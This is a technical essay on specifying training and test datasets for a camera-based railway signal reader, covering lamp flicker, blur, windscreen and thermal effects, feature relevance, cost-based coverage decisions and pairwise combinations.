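If one of the pulsing French lamps were lit for 3 milliseconds in every 10, a camera with a 1-millisecond exposure starting at a random moment would miss the light completely 60% of the time. This would happen whenever the exposure began during the first 6 of the 7 dark milliseconds, because it would end before the lamp lit again. The lamp would be lit for the whole exposure only 20% of the time, and for part of it the remaining 20%.

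If the cycle lasts T, the lamp is lit for L and the exposure lasts e, the chance of missing the lamp is (T − L − e)/T, as long as the exposure is shorter than the dark period. With longer exposures the lamp always appears, but its brightness can still vary between images unless the exposure lasts a whole number of cycles. For example, if the lamp is lit for 3 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond cycle, a 10-millisecond exposure collects exactly 3 milliseconds of light whenever it starts. A 15-millisecond exposure collects between 3 and 6, so the same lamp can look twice as bright in one image as in another.

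Taking more images may not help. A camera that takes exactly 25 images a second takes one every 40 milliseconds, or every four cycles, so each image shows the lamp at the same point in its cycle. If the lamp is dark in one image, it is also dark in the next ones. In practice, the camera's clock and the power supply drift apart slightly, so the lamp seems to go slowly on and off, like a blinking signal.

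The 3 milliseconds are an assumption, and real lamps differ. Older filament lamps dim only slightly between pulses because the filament stays hot, so a dataset filmed before a railway changed to LEDs might contain no flicker. The candidate features are therefore the type of lamp, the exposure time and the number of images per second, all of which an engineer can record.

### Speed

Higher speed affects a driver mainly by leaving less time to read a signal. At 160 km/h, or 44.4 metres a second, a driver who first sees a signal at 200 metres reaches it in 4.5 seconds. At 40 km/h the same distance takes 18 seconds. For a component that reads one image at a time, higher speed instead makes the signal less sharp, because it moves across the image during the exposure.

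The amount of movement follows from the geometry of a simple camera that points straight ahead. The signal appears fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels, X is the sideways distance from the camera's line of travel to the signal, and Z is the distance ahead. As the train approaches at speed v, the signal moves outwards at fXv/Z² pixels a second. Multiplying this speed by the exposure time gives the length of the blur. The table assumes a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a signal 3 metres to the side, a train speed of 160 km/h, an exposure of 10 milliseconds and a lamp 20 centimetres across.

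| Distance to signal | Blur | Width of lamp in image | Time until the train passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.07 pixels | 2 pixels | 4.5 s |
| 100 m | 0.27 pixels | 4 pixels | 2.3 s |
| 50 m | 1.1 pixels | 8 pixels | 1.1 s |
| 20 m | 6.7 pixels | 20 pixels | 0.5 s |

At 100 metres the blur is about a quarter of a pixel, which would probably affect few models. At 20 metres it is a third of the lamp's width, but by then it is much too late to brake. So if the model has to classify the lamp early enough to brake, Picard and colleagues are probably right that speed matters less to it than to a driver, at least for this kind of blur.

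The formula leaves out vibration. If the camera turns up and down or sideways at one degree a second, the whole image shifts by 0.35 pixels during the exposure, whatever the distance. That is more than the blur from forward motion at 100 metres. A lens strong enough to make signals readable from 500 metres would increase the shift in proportion to its focal length, to about 1.7 pixels for a focal length of 10,000 pixels. Trains usually shake more at high speed and on rough track, so speed could affect the model mainly through vibration, and the list should also include track condition.

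Speed also blurs the foreground much more than the signal. A post 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side smears across 27 pixels. A model that receives the whole image could therefore infer the train's speed from the foreground even when the lamp stays sharp. That would be enough for the model to use the shortcut between sharpness and red described earlier.

Shortening the exposure from 10 milliseconds to 1 would reduce all of this blur to a tenth, but the camera would then miss the pulsing lamp 60% of the time.

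### Windscreens, focus and heat

For several decades the car industry accepted a windscreen if it had little effect on what people saw through it. *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023) argues that this is no longer enough, because "a camera is not a human observer". A curved windscreen acts as a weak extra lens. Drivers do not notice the effect, but it can show up in images from a camera with a long lens and a fine sensor.

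Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*, tested how small optical distortions affect two networks that interpret street scenes. They calculated how the distortions would change an image, checked the calculation against measurements of a real windscreen, and applied it to street photographs. One network was trained on images from a camera on a car's roof, with no glass in front of it. The other came from CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company.

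Both networks did worse as the distortions grew. Loss of focus did more harm than astigmatism, which blurs lines in some directions more than in others. The roof-camera network also became increasingly overconfident, because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. This is also a safety concern, since a system might rely on low confidence as a warning.

Wolf and colleagues also found that the industry's two usual measures of a windscreen did not predict how well a network would perform behind it. These are refractive power, or how strongly the glass bends light, and the modulation transfer function, which gives the share of contrast that survives at a chosen level of detail. Two measures that cover the whole range of detail were better predictors. A windscreen could therefore meet its specification and still make the network perform worse.

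These results come from simulated distortions spread evenly over a chosen range, so they do not show how much harm a typical windscreen does. Wolf and colleagues cite an earlier study in which windscreen distortions lowered the accuracy of traffic-sign recognition by up to ten percent. Reading signs is closer to reading railway signals than labelling whole street scenes is. If a railway films from the front of a test train and later moves the camera behind the cab window, it makes the same change as a carmaker who trains on roof-camera images, so the type of windscreen belongs on its list.

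Temperature can also put a camera out of focus. *OCAMS* (2017) describes the cameras of OSIRIS-REx, a spacecraft that visited an asteroid. Between −20 °C and +30 °C, the best setting of one camera's focus motor moved by about 1,000 steps. That camera is essentially a telescope, so an ordinary railway camera would be less sensitive, but one with a fixed focus has no motor to correct the error. Loss of focus was the most harmful distortion in the windscreen simulations, so temperature could plausibly affect a signal reader in this way. None of these studies traces the whole effect from a cold lens to a misread signal.

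The better-known effect of heat is noise. A warm sensor releases electrons even in complete darkness, and the camera counts them as light. *Validating the Local Volume Mapper acquisition and guiding hardware* (2022) reports that in a small camera for an astronomical telescope, each pixel collected about 300 of these electrons a second at a sensor temperature of about 75 °C. Better cooling lowered the temperature to about 49 °C and the count to 21 a second.

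The air in that laboratory stayed at about 20 °C, but the camera's electronics heated the sensor, and the camera's mounting determined how much of the heat escaped. An operational design domain that lists air temperature therefore does not describe the relevant condition, the sensor's temperature, which could differ greatly between two trains on the same winter morning. Many cameras can report the sensor's temperature, and that is the value to store with each image.

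The false electrons matter less when the exposure is short. At 300 a second, a pixel gains 3 in 10 milliseconds, whereas it can collect thousands of electrons from a daylight scene. The effect is more likely to show in dark parts of the image at night. Kodukula, Katrawala and colleagues (2020), in *Stagioni*, found a similar pattern when they warmed a commercial image sensor with a heat gun. Circuits inside the sensor controlled the noise up to a certain temperature, above which it rose sharply. With low-light camera settings, the rise began at only about 52 °C.

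Because of this threshold, a dataset can easily give false reassurance. If the sensor never exceeds 45 °C while the engineers are filming, temperature will seem to have no effect, and the images will not show what happens at 60 °C. Kodukula and colleagues also simulated a camera with a processor stacked beneath the sensor, and one watt of computing heated the sensor to about 61 °C. So if the engineers decide to run the signal reader inside the camera long after they have finished the dataset, the added heat could push the sensor past its threshold.

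Kodukula and colleagues cite work in which image classification became less accurate as the sensor warmed up, but they did not test a safety-critical model. Even a harmless amount of noise can carry information. *Determining Image Sensor Temperature Using Dark Current* (2019) presents a method for determining a sensor's temperature from the noise in its images. A model could in principle do the same and learn to use the temperature as a shortcut.

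### Changes of light

Picard and colleagues' other example from drivers' experience was a change of contrast, such as at the end of a tunnel. A driver's pupils narrow within a second or so, but the retina adjusts more slowly and can take many minutes to regain full sensitivity in the dark. Drivers can also lower a visor, look away from the sun or remember what the signal showed a moment ago.

A camera with automatic exposure measures the brightness of recent images and adjusts the exposure time, the amplification of the sensor signal, or both. It often adjusts faster than the eye, but the adjustment still lasts for several images. If it takes half a second, a train leaving a tunnel at 160 km/h travels 22 metres while the images are washed out.

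A more lasting problem is that automatic exposure usually aims for a suitable average brightness across the whole image, and a signal lamp takes up only a tiny part of it. On a dark night, the camera will choose a long exposure to suit the surroundings. The lamp may then saturate its pixels in all three colours, and a red light can come out white in the middle. People may find a bright red lamp dazzling at night, but they are unlikely to mistake it for a white one.

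So contrast changes belong on the list for the model too, though for different reasons than for the driver. Several features that seemed separate also depend on exposure. In bright sun the camera shortens the exposure, and flicker returns. In the dark it lengthens the exposure and raises the amplification, which increases blur and heat-related noise. An engineer who recorded only the light level would see the combined effect but could not tell which of these was responsible, so it is better to list exposure time and amplification as separate features.

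### Turning mist into contrast

By now the list contains both conditions in the world, such as mist, and properties of images, such as contrast. In their work on runways, Cappi and colleagues translate the conditions into image properties, because the component receives only images and an engineer can measure an image's properties directly.

Operating conditions are easiest to translate into image features when they are geometric. The aircraft may be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point on the runway, and may point up to 10 degrees to either side. Engineers can use these ranges, similar ranges for the aircraft's other angles, and the camera's focal length to calculate where the runway can appear in the image and how large it can be. The blur table lists the size of a signal lamp in the image, which grows from 2 pixels at 200 metres to 20 pixels at 20 metres.

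Weather is harder to translate. Cappi and colleagues suggest that mist could be expressed as a range of contrast and brightness, but add that engineers must justify the translation. Mist weakens the light from an object and adds scattered light of its own. In uniform mist, contrast falls by the same proportion with every further metre. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as roughly the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. When visibility is 1,000 metres, an object therefore keeps about 86% of its contrast at 50 metres, 55% at 200 metres and 22% at 500 metres.

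Mist therefore produces many levels of contrast within one image. Engineers who imitated it by lowering the contrast of a clear photograph evenly would make the nearest bush as faint as the distant signal, and would leave out the halo that mist creates around a lamp.

The same image property can also have several causes. Low sun and a dirty windscreen, like mist, reduce contrast. If the specification mentioned only contrast, a team could satisfy it with images taken through dirty glass and never film in mist. If it mentioned only mist, the team might collect only mild cases. The list should include both mist and contrast, along with the reasoning that connects them.

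### What both procedures miss

Tracing the path of light into the camera shows what can change an image, but not which changes coincide in the data. In the earlier example, where red signals were filmed with a separate camera, the problem comes from the filming schedule, and the optical path contains nothing unusual. To find such problems, engineers have to examine how they collect the data as well as what the camera does.

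Both procedures also list features that people can name. Cappi and colleagues even require that each parameter be understandable by a human, which is sensible if somebody has to check the dataset against it. But the patterns a network uses may not have names. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) make this point about automated driving in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*. They consider any list of factors such as daylight and weather prone to incompleteness, because such factors may not capture everything that matters in the data.

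Willers and colleagues, who also work at Bosch, still recommend starting with such a list. They would add small differences in how sensors are mounted from one vehicle to the next, and sensor ageing over the product's life. Both are easy to forget when a project films with a single new camera. They also warn that the world changes after the engineers have finished, for instance when new vehicles appear on the road. A railway that replaces its filament lamps with LEDs would have to go through the list again.

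Their second step is to analyse the raw data, for example by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Similar images get similar numbers, so engineers can look for regions with few examples and find or create images to fill them. This could reveal gaps that nobody had thought of.

Willers and colleagues propose the method without testing it. The autoencoder learns only from images that the project already has, so if they all come from one camera behind one windscreen, it has no examples of how another windscreen would change them.

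## Deciding which features the dataset must cover

A thorough search can produce hundreds of candidate features, and no railway can afford to film its signals under every one of them, so somebody has to choose, usually before there is a trained model to test. Picard and colleagues ask for a selection process that is systematic and "(economically) reasonable". They would include features that affect drivers, such as speed, even though these may matter much less to the model. Covering such a feature before anyone has shown that it is model-relevant is *precautionary inclusion*. Picard and colleagues do not say how to weigh this precaution against its cost. There is a good case for it, though a better one for some features than for others, and spending on it needs a limit.

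### Why cover a feature before anyone has tested it

Precaution is necessary because engineers cannot measure a feature's relevance before collecting the data. Often they have not chosen an algorithm by then, and some uncertainty remains even when the algorithm and training data are fixed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports an experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training. They were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The standard deviation rose to 0.8 points on photographs with greatly reduced contrast and to 2.4 points on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on the altered ones.

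All the copies did badly at low contrast, and the seed affected only how badly. A medical experiment in the same paper is closer to the signal reader's problem. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

The dataset may also outlast the model. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which developers collect a deployed model's mistakes, label those scenes correctly and train the next version on the enlarged dataset. Developers may also plan data collection so that several projects can use the same data. A feature that hardly affects the current model may therefore affect a later one. The 2020 experiments illustrate how much models can differ. Their second classifier, BiT, was larger than the first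 and had already been trained on a much bigger collection of images.

| Test photographs | ResNet-50, average accuracy | BiT, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Motion blur added | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Contrast reduced | 9.1% | 46.2% |

These are artificial distortions at the benchmark's highest level, and both models are old, so a modern signal reader could behave quite differently. But if a railway replaced a model like BiT with one like ResNet-50, perhaps to fit a smaller computer, blur and low contrast would matter far more than before. The engineers could discover this without another season of filming if the dataset already contained suitable images. Once the railway changes its cameras or lamps, though, the old images represent the service less well, whichever features they cover.

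If people find a feature difficult, that is some evidence that it will affect the model. Fog, for example, scatters a lamp's light before it reaches an eye or a camera, and no processing can recover the lost information. But people also struggle for human reasons, such as getting tired, looking down at the controls and needing time to react. Engineers should therefore ask why drivers find a condition hard. Low contrast is hard largely because it weakens the signal, so it will probably affect the model too. Drivers struggle with speed mostly because they have less time, which is a much weaker reason to expect trouble for a component that reads single images. Picard and colleagues treat the two alike, but drivers' difficulty is better evidence for including contrast than for including speed.

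Omitting a feature that matters is worse than covering one that doesn't. Covering an unnecessary feature wastes money on filming, storage, labelling and training. But if engineers omit a feature that matters, they will probably omit it from the test data too. The test score will then look good, and the weakness will first appear in service. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the US road safety regulator stepped up an investigation of about 3.2 million Teslas in March 2026, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. It is examining whether the cars' driver-assistance system recognises when glare or dust has reduced visibility. The investigation does not prove that the system has this weakness, and outsiders do not know how well Tesla's data covered glare. But if the weakness exists, it already affects millions of cars on the road, in conditions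 that every driver knows.

An unneeded feature can also have side effects. Extra images of a rare condition, for example, change the proportions of the dataset. Picard and colleagues require "innocuity", which means that the dataset should specify nothing beyond the intended function unless the engineers demonstrate that the additions do not harm safety.

Finally, a railway will probably want to know whether the signal reader is better than a driver, which is a reason to cover human-salient features even if they turn out not to affect the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver misreads one signal in 100,000 at normal contrast and one in 1,000 at low contrast, while the model misreads one in 10,000 at either. Contrast doesn't affect the model, but the driver makes fewer errors overall only if less than about 9% of signals appear at low contrast. A test set without low-contrast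 images would make the driver look more accurate even on a foggy line where the model makes fewer errors. This reason applies mainly to test data, and only if somebody has measured drivers under the same conditions.

### Every relevant feature, or the fewest that predict well

Researchers have long studied how to select features, mostly to decide which inputs a model should receive. These features predict the right answer, such as whether a patient is ill. The definitions from this research also work for coverage, where the features are operating conditions and predict whether the model makes a mistake.

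Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, distinguish two degrees of relevance. Let Y be the outcome, X a feature and S all the other features. X is *strongly relevant* if learning its value can change the probability of Y even when S is already known, so that p(Y | X, S) differs from p(Y | S) for some values that can occur. X is *weakly relevant* if it adds no information about Y to S but does add some to a smaller subset of S. X is irrelevant if it adds none to any subset of S.

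Their example has five yes/no features. The label Y is yes when exactly one of X1 and X2 is yes. X4 is always the opposite of X2, and X5 is always the opposite of X3. X1 is strongly relevant because nothing can replace it. X2 and X4 are weakly relevant because each can replace the other, while X3 and X5 are irrelevant. Train speed could be weakly relevant too. If it causes misreadings only by blurring the image, it helps predict them only when nobody has measured the blur.

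Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*, distinguish finding the smallest set of features that allows the best possible classification from finding every feature that is strongly or weakly relevant. They prove that the smallest set contains no weakly relevant features, under conditions that measurement noise usually ensures. That set would leave out the train's speed once blur was listed as a feature.

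Engineers need to find every relevant feature to cover, because features that duplicate each other in one dataset may not do so in another. A model given the five features as inputs could learn to use either X2 or X4, and engineers could not tell which by testing it on data in which the two are always opposite. If X2 and X4 stopped being opposite in service, a model that used one would keep working and a model that used the other would fail. Lamp colour and image sharpness could duplicate each other in recordings of normal running. Engineers could find out which of them the model used only from fast approaches to red signals, and they are unlikely to ask for these unless speed is on their list. They can safely drop a weakly relevant feature if they know that it acts only through another feature that the dataset covers, and that no change of equipment or practice will alter this.

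A search for the smallest set of features can also select one that is useless for new cases. Kohavi and John describe an algorithm that looks for the fewest features that determine the answer for every training example. Given medical records, it would choose the patient's social security number, which identifies each patient and therefore each diagnosis, but can't help diagnose anyone new. In a signal dataset, it could choose the exact time of each image, which has the same problem.

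Selecting features for accuracy can also leave out dangerous conditions. Suppose a condition raises the chance of a misreading from almost nothing to 40%. A predictor that aims only to be right as often as possible would still predict "no mistake" every time, whether or not it knew about the condition. The smallest set of features needed for the best accuracy would therefore omit the condition, even though a safety engineer would want to know about it. Nilsson and colleagues use a similar example to correct Kohavi and John, who had thought that the best classifier needs every strongly relevant feature.

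Nilsson and colleagues also define relevance to a particular classifier, which is close to what model-relevant means here. A feature is relevant to a classifier if replacing its value with another drawn at random from the same distribution, with everything else unchanged, can change the output. This definition avoids the question of what an ideal predictor would need, but engineers can apply it only once they have a classifier.

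Finding every relevant feature is much harder than finding the smallest set. Some features matter only in combination, as short exposures and pulsing lamps do. Nilsson and colleagues prove that, in general, determining whether a feature is weakly relevant requires testing it with every combination of the others. For one of 30 candidates, that means more than 500 million combinations. *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (2011) notes that an exact solution is therefore feasible only for the smallest systems. Faster methods exist for data that meet stricter assumptions, but they still need data, which the engineers do not have yet.

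### When coverage is worth its cost

Engineers who cannot calculate a feature's relevance can still work out how likely relevance would have to be to justify the cost of covering the feature. In an invented example, covering a feature costs €50,000, and a weakness that first appears in service costs €10 million. If the model has a weakness connected with the feature, the extra data expose it 80% of the time.

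If p is the chance that the feature is relevant in this sense, coverage saves p × 0.8 × €10 million on average. That exceeds the cost when

p > 50,000 / (0.8 × 10,000,000) = 0.00625.

Coverage therefore pays if the chance of relevance is above 0.625%, or 1 in 160. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Break-even chance of relevance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.625% |
| Coverage costs €500,000 | 6.25% |
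| A weakness in service costs €1 million | 6.25% |
| The extra data expose a weakness only 10% of the time | 5% |
| Other tests would expose half of such weaknesses anyway, so coverage raises the figure from 50% to 80% | 1.67% |

The rule is useful when experts disagree. If their estimates for train speed range from 2% to 40%, they don't need to settle the argument, because every estimate is above the threshold in the original example. If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, a small experiment may narrow the range. The rule doesn't help people choose between 0.5% and 0.7%, because nobody can judge such small chances that precisely.

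It also leaves out the cost of repairing a weakness that is found early. If the repair cost €1 million, early discovery would save €9 million and the threshold would rise slightly, to about 0.69%.

A more serious omission is harm that is not measured in money. Transport authorities put a monetary value on preventing a death when they compare safety measures, but a railway's duty to its passengers does not depend only on that calculation. Raising the assumed loss is a poor remedy because a large enough loss would justify covering every feature. A project can instead require coverage of some conditions regardless of the calculation, such as any in which a red signal could plausibly look like permission to proceed.

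### Objections

The rule applies to each feature separately, as if the budget were unlimited. Suppose 30 features pass and each costs €50,000, but the project has only €500,000. It can then pay for only 10 of them, so a precaution against one danger leaves less protection against the others.

The features should be ranked by the expected saving for each euro spent. Under the same assumptions of 80% and €10 million, if fast approaches to red signals cost €100,000 to film and have a 10% chance of being relevant, covering them saves €800,000 on average, or €8 for each euro. If recording with a warm camera costs €20,000 and has only a 5% chance of being relevant, it saves €400,000 on average, or €20 for each euro, so it should come first even though it is less likely to matter.

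This ranking is only a guide, because one recording can cover several features. A night run at full speed in the rain covers light, speed and weather. Abbaspour and colleagues describe planning collection so that vehicles cover as many of the required conditions jointly as they can in as few kilometres as possible. However, the number of combinations grows much faster than the list of features.

The objection that this argument admits every feature is partly right. Hardly anyone would swear that a feature's chance of relevance is below 1 in 160, even for the day of the week, so the threshold excludes very few features that have a plausible route to the image. In practice, budget limits will account for most exclusions among them. But a feature does need some route by which it could affect the model. Noise in the cab may distract a driver, but it does not alter the image. The day of the week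 does not alter the image either, though it could become associated with the answer if the crew filmed all the red signals on Sundays. The time recorded with each image is enough to check for that, at no extra cost.

A long list of familiar conditions can also look complete when it isn't. A reviewer who sees plenty of images for each of rain, fog, snow, glare and speed may stop looking for other conditions. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) warn in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that descriptions of the operating domain often turn out to be incomplete. Experts usually write them early in a project, and some relations between parameters are almost impossible to define beforehand, for instance when they depend on the weather.

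The team, from the German Aerospace Center, proposes deriving the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded combination of conditions, such as a speed and a temperature, becomes a point with a bell-shaped score around it, which is 1 at the point and falls towards zero with distance. For a new combination, the method merges the scores from all the points, a₁, a₂ and so on, into 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, so scores of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.7. The combination is inside the domain if the result reaches a set threshold. Applied to a signal dataset, the method might show that nobody had filmed at 150 km/h in severe frost, although both speed and temperature were on the list. It could not identify gaps in a parameter that nobody had recorded.

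The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends combining this kind of analysis, which starts from the data, with one that starts from the operating domain. It also acknowledges that it can be hard to anticipate how novelty will enter a domain. There is therefore a real risk that people will mistake the list for a complete one, but removing the familiar conditions would not make it more complete.

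Familiar features may also crowd out the ones that engineers find by analysing the camera. Everybody on a project understands rain, and drivers will mention it, but they are unlikely to mention a warm image sensor. The ranking helps because familiarity alone doesn't raise a feature's position. Drivers' experience can raise the estimated chance that a feature is relevant, but so can a data sheet that shows noise increasing with heat. The people making the estimates may still find familiar dangers easier to imagine, so a project would do well to reserve part of its budget for features that no driver mentioned.

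### Cover, record or leave out

Engineers can handle a feature in three ways. They can cover it by specifying a range and collecting images to fill that range. They can record it as metadata without controlling how it varies, so that somebody can check later whether errors correlate with it. Or they can leave it out and write down the reason.

Recording a feature often takes little effort and lets engineers postpone deciding whether the dataset must cover it, but it cannot supply images that nobody took. A temperature log from a mild autumn will not show how the camera performs in July. The written reason for leaving a feature out matters because it may stop being true. If engineers leave out flicker because a line has only filament lamps, whoever later installs LEDs needs to know that the decision should be reconsidered.

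Speed is worth covering, mainly for reasons other than the one drivers would give. Vibration at higher speeds could blur the image, and because trains usually slow down for red signals, the model could learn to associate sharpness with red. Any comparison with drivers also has to include the speeds at which they do better or worse. Ordinary running supplies most speeds cheaply, but fast approaches to red signals are expensive because a railway would have to stage them on a closed line or simulate them. Speed doesn't have to be an input to the model, and making it one could create a new shortcut.

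The case for covering changes of contrast is simpler, because low contrast makes signals harder for both people and models to read, and automatic exposure lags behind sudden changes in brightness. Trains already pass through tunnels, so filming these changes costs little. The specification should require signals that are visible just after the train leaves a tunnel, because a dataset could otherwise contain hundreds of tunnel exits with no signal in view while the exposure adjusts.

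Air temperature is worth recording, but the camera's own temperature is what could affect the image. Before paying to film across the seasons, engineers can photograph a lamp on a test bench with the camera at several temperatures. If the images change noticeably within the range expected in service, the dataset should cover camera temperature, especially at night. If they don't, recording camera temperature is enough, and engineers can write down the test result as the reason for not covering it.

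Few drivers would think to mention the phase of the moon, but it may matter to a vision system. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 145* concerns a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light in July 2021. Its owner filmed the mistake and complained that the car kept trying to slow down. The moon was almost full that week, and Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* describes it as hanging low in the sky. The evidence is thin because it comes from one owner's video.

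A signal dataset need not cover the moon's phase. A full moon brightens the background by a few tenths of a lux at most. The phase affects the background only through the light level, which the dataset already covers, and a new camera or timetable will not change that. In Kohavi and John's terms, the phase is at most weakly relevant here, and engineers can safely drop it.

The moon can also appear in the image as a bright disc. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, it would be about 18 pixels wide, compared with 2 for a signal lamp 200 metres away. The danger then depends on whether the moon is low, unclouded and in front of the camera, which is hard to tell from its phase alone.

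Picard and colleagues' signal reader receives a box around the signal, so the moon could mislead it only by appearing inside that box. The moon is more likely to mislead the component that draws the box, so that component's dataset should include low moons as examples of things that are not signals. Engineers can leave the moon's phase out of the features for the signal reader's dataset and give these reasons. They don't need to record the phase, because anyone can calculate the moon's phase and position from each image's time and GPS location, which are already needed to check the sun's elevation.

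## Setting ranges, proportions and combinations

A requirement that the dataset "shall cover train speed" is too vague to check, because two images, one at 20 km/h and one at 150 km/h, would arguably satisfy it. Once engineers have decided to cover a feature, they must still specify which values the data must include, how often each must appear, and which other features they must be combined with, and these choices determine most of the cost of covering the feature.

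### From a feature to a requirement

A checkable requirement needs a unit, a range, a distribution over that range, a source for the measurement and a tolerance. Even choosing the unit takes some thought. Picard and colleagues translate "day and night" into a light level between X and Y lumens, and note that it could also mean a range of sun elevations. Lumens measure the total output of a lamp, so lux, which measures the light falling on a surface, would suit a scene better. Light level also doesn't always follow sun elevation, because a floodlit station can be bright at midnight and heavy cloud can make noon dim.

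The railway appendix of Cappi and colleagues' Dataset Definition Standard often leaves out numbers. It grades fog as "strong", "low" or "no", and the distance to the signal as "close", "medium" or "large". Two people could grade the same image differently, with no way to show who was right. The next table gives fuller requirements for the signal reader, with invented figures.

| Feature | Unit and range | Distribution | Source | Tolerance |
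|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun elevation | Degrees, −71 to 71 | Same share in each 10° band as in a year of service | Calculated from GPS position and time | A tenth of each band's share |
| Train speed | km/h, 0 to 160 | At least 10% of recordings in each band of 40 km/h | Speedometer | 2 km/h |
| Visibility | Metres, from 200 upwards | At least 5% of recordings below 1,000 m | Sensor on the train | 10% of the reading |
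| Sensor temperature | °C, −10 to 70 | At least 30 night recordings in each 20° band | Camera's own reading | 2 °C |

The source of the data used to set a range can matter as much as the range itself. Cappi and colleagues suggest that meteorological data may supply part of the information about fog, but a cutting can be foggy while the nearest weather station is in sunshine.

### Covering the range and matching the proportions

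A dataset is *complete* if it covers the operational design domain according to stated criteria. It is *representative* if it covers the full range of every parameter and each parameter follows its specified distribution. Cappi and colleagues use these definitions, which come from work on aviation standards, in their study of runway images. A signal dataset with a few recordings in every speed band could be complete, but it would be far from representative if trains in service mostly run at 120 km/h.

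Matching each parameter separately is not enough. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) proposes specifying the shares of combined conditions. The first row below gives the paper's example, and the second describes an invented dataset.

| | Fine day | Fine night | Rainy day | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
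| Dataset | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0% |

Both rows have 60% day and 70% fine weather, so the dataset would pass a check of each feature on its own even though it contains no rainy nights.

Kuwajima and colleagues treat the test data as part of the model's requirements and the training data as part of its design. This helps explain why the two need different proportions of operating conditions. A condition that makes up 0.5% of service may supply too few training examples for the model to learn from, so the Dataset Definition Standard allows difficult or critical situations to be substantially over-represented in training data. Test data used to estimate performance in service must contain the operating conditions in the proportions expected there.

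Suppose a signal reader misreads 0.1% of signals in clear air and 3% in fog, and that 2% of signals in service appear in fog. Its error rate in service is then 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 3%, or about 0.16%. A test set made up half of foggy images would give 1.55%, nearly ten times too high, while one without fog would give 0.1%. Engineers can still use the half-foggy set if they have recorded the visibility for each image, by calculating the two error rates separately and weighting them by the shares expected in service. This also gives a more precise estimate of the error rate in fog, because a representative set of 3,000 images would contain only about 60 foggy ones.

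The same distinction applies to the signal states. Picard and colleagues recommend keeping these classes in the proportions found in operation, but accept a bias towards safety if it is justified. For instance, extra red signals in the training data would probably make a model more likely to classify an unclear image as red. That would delay some trains, but a false red is usually less dangerous than a false green.

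A model can also have a low overall error rate but perform poorly in one condition. Kuwajima and colleagues therefore set a separate performance target for each combination of conditions. In their example, a driving system must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, but 85% of each by night, because the mix of road users changes.

### Checking the sun's elevation

Picard and colleagues describe in detail how to check the sun elevations in a dataset. The sun's height changes the shadows in a landscape and can cause lens flare, so their specification includes a histogram of sun elevations. A short program calculates the sun's elevation for each image from its GPS position and time, counts the images in each elevation category, and compares the counts with the specified histogram. The dataset passes if the error in each category is at most 10%.

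That tolerance has two possible meanings. If the specification requires 5% of the images to be in some band, a tolerance of 10 percentage points would let a dataset with no images in the band pass, while a tolerance of a tenth of the specified share would require between 4.5% and 5.5%. The pseudocode stores the tolerance as 0.1 and leaves the comparison to a function whose definition is not given. For a rare but dangerous condition such as very low sun, only the stricter meaning is useful, and a minimum number of recordings would be better still.

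The program also counts images, so a single long stop could fill a band. If a train waits at a red signal for two minutes while the camera takes ten images a second, it adds 1,200 images with the sun in almost the same position. Counting recordings instead would avoid this. Elevation also does not show whether the sun was in front of the camera or behind it. Cappi and colleagues list the sun's direction relative to the train as a separate feature, and calculating it requires knowing which way the camera was pointing.

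None of this is possible unless the crew recorded the position, time and heading. Engineers can sometimes find a substitute for missing metadata, but it is usually worse. The real images in the runway study came from online landing videos that do not give the aircraft's distance, so Cappi and colleagues used the time left until landing instead, reasoning that aircraft land at comparable speeds. On a railway, the time left until a train reaches a signal could not replace distance in this way, because trains approach signals at very different speeds.

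### Counting combinations

Some failures need two conditions at once, such as a pulsing lamp and a short exposure. Filming every combination to guard against these failures can take too long. Twelve features with three levels each have 3¹² = 531,441 combinations, and filming each for one minute would take just over a year without stopping. A thirteenth three-level feature would triple the number of combinations to 1,594,323.

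Software testers often settle for *pairwise coverage*, which requires every value of each feature to appear at least once with every value of each other feature. Twelve features with three values each form 66 pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of values, which makes 594 combinations. A thirteenth such feature would add 12 × 9 = 108. One image contains 66 of the original 594, so a few well-chosen recordings can cover many of them. If there are only four features, nine recordings can cover every pairwise combination.

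| Recording | Light | Weather | Speed | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Slow | Red |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Medium | Yellow |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Fast | Green |
| 4 | Dusk | Clear | Medium | Green |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Fast | Red |
| 6 | Dusk | Fog | Slow | Yellow |
| 7 | Night | Clear | Fast | Yellow |
| 8 | Night | Rain | Slow | Green |
| 9 | Night | Fog | Medium | Red |

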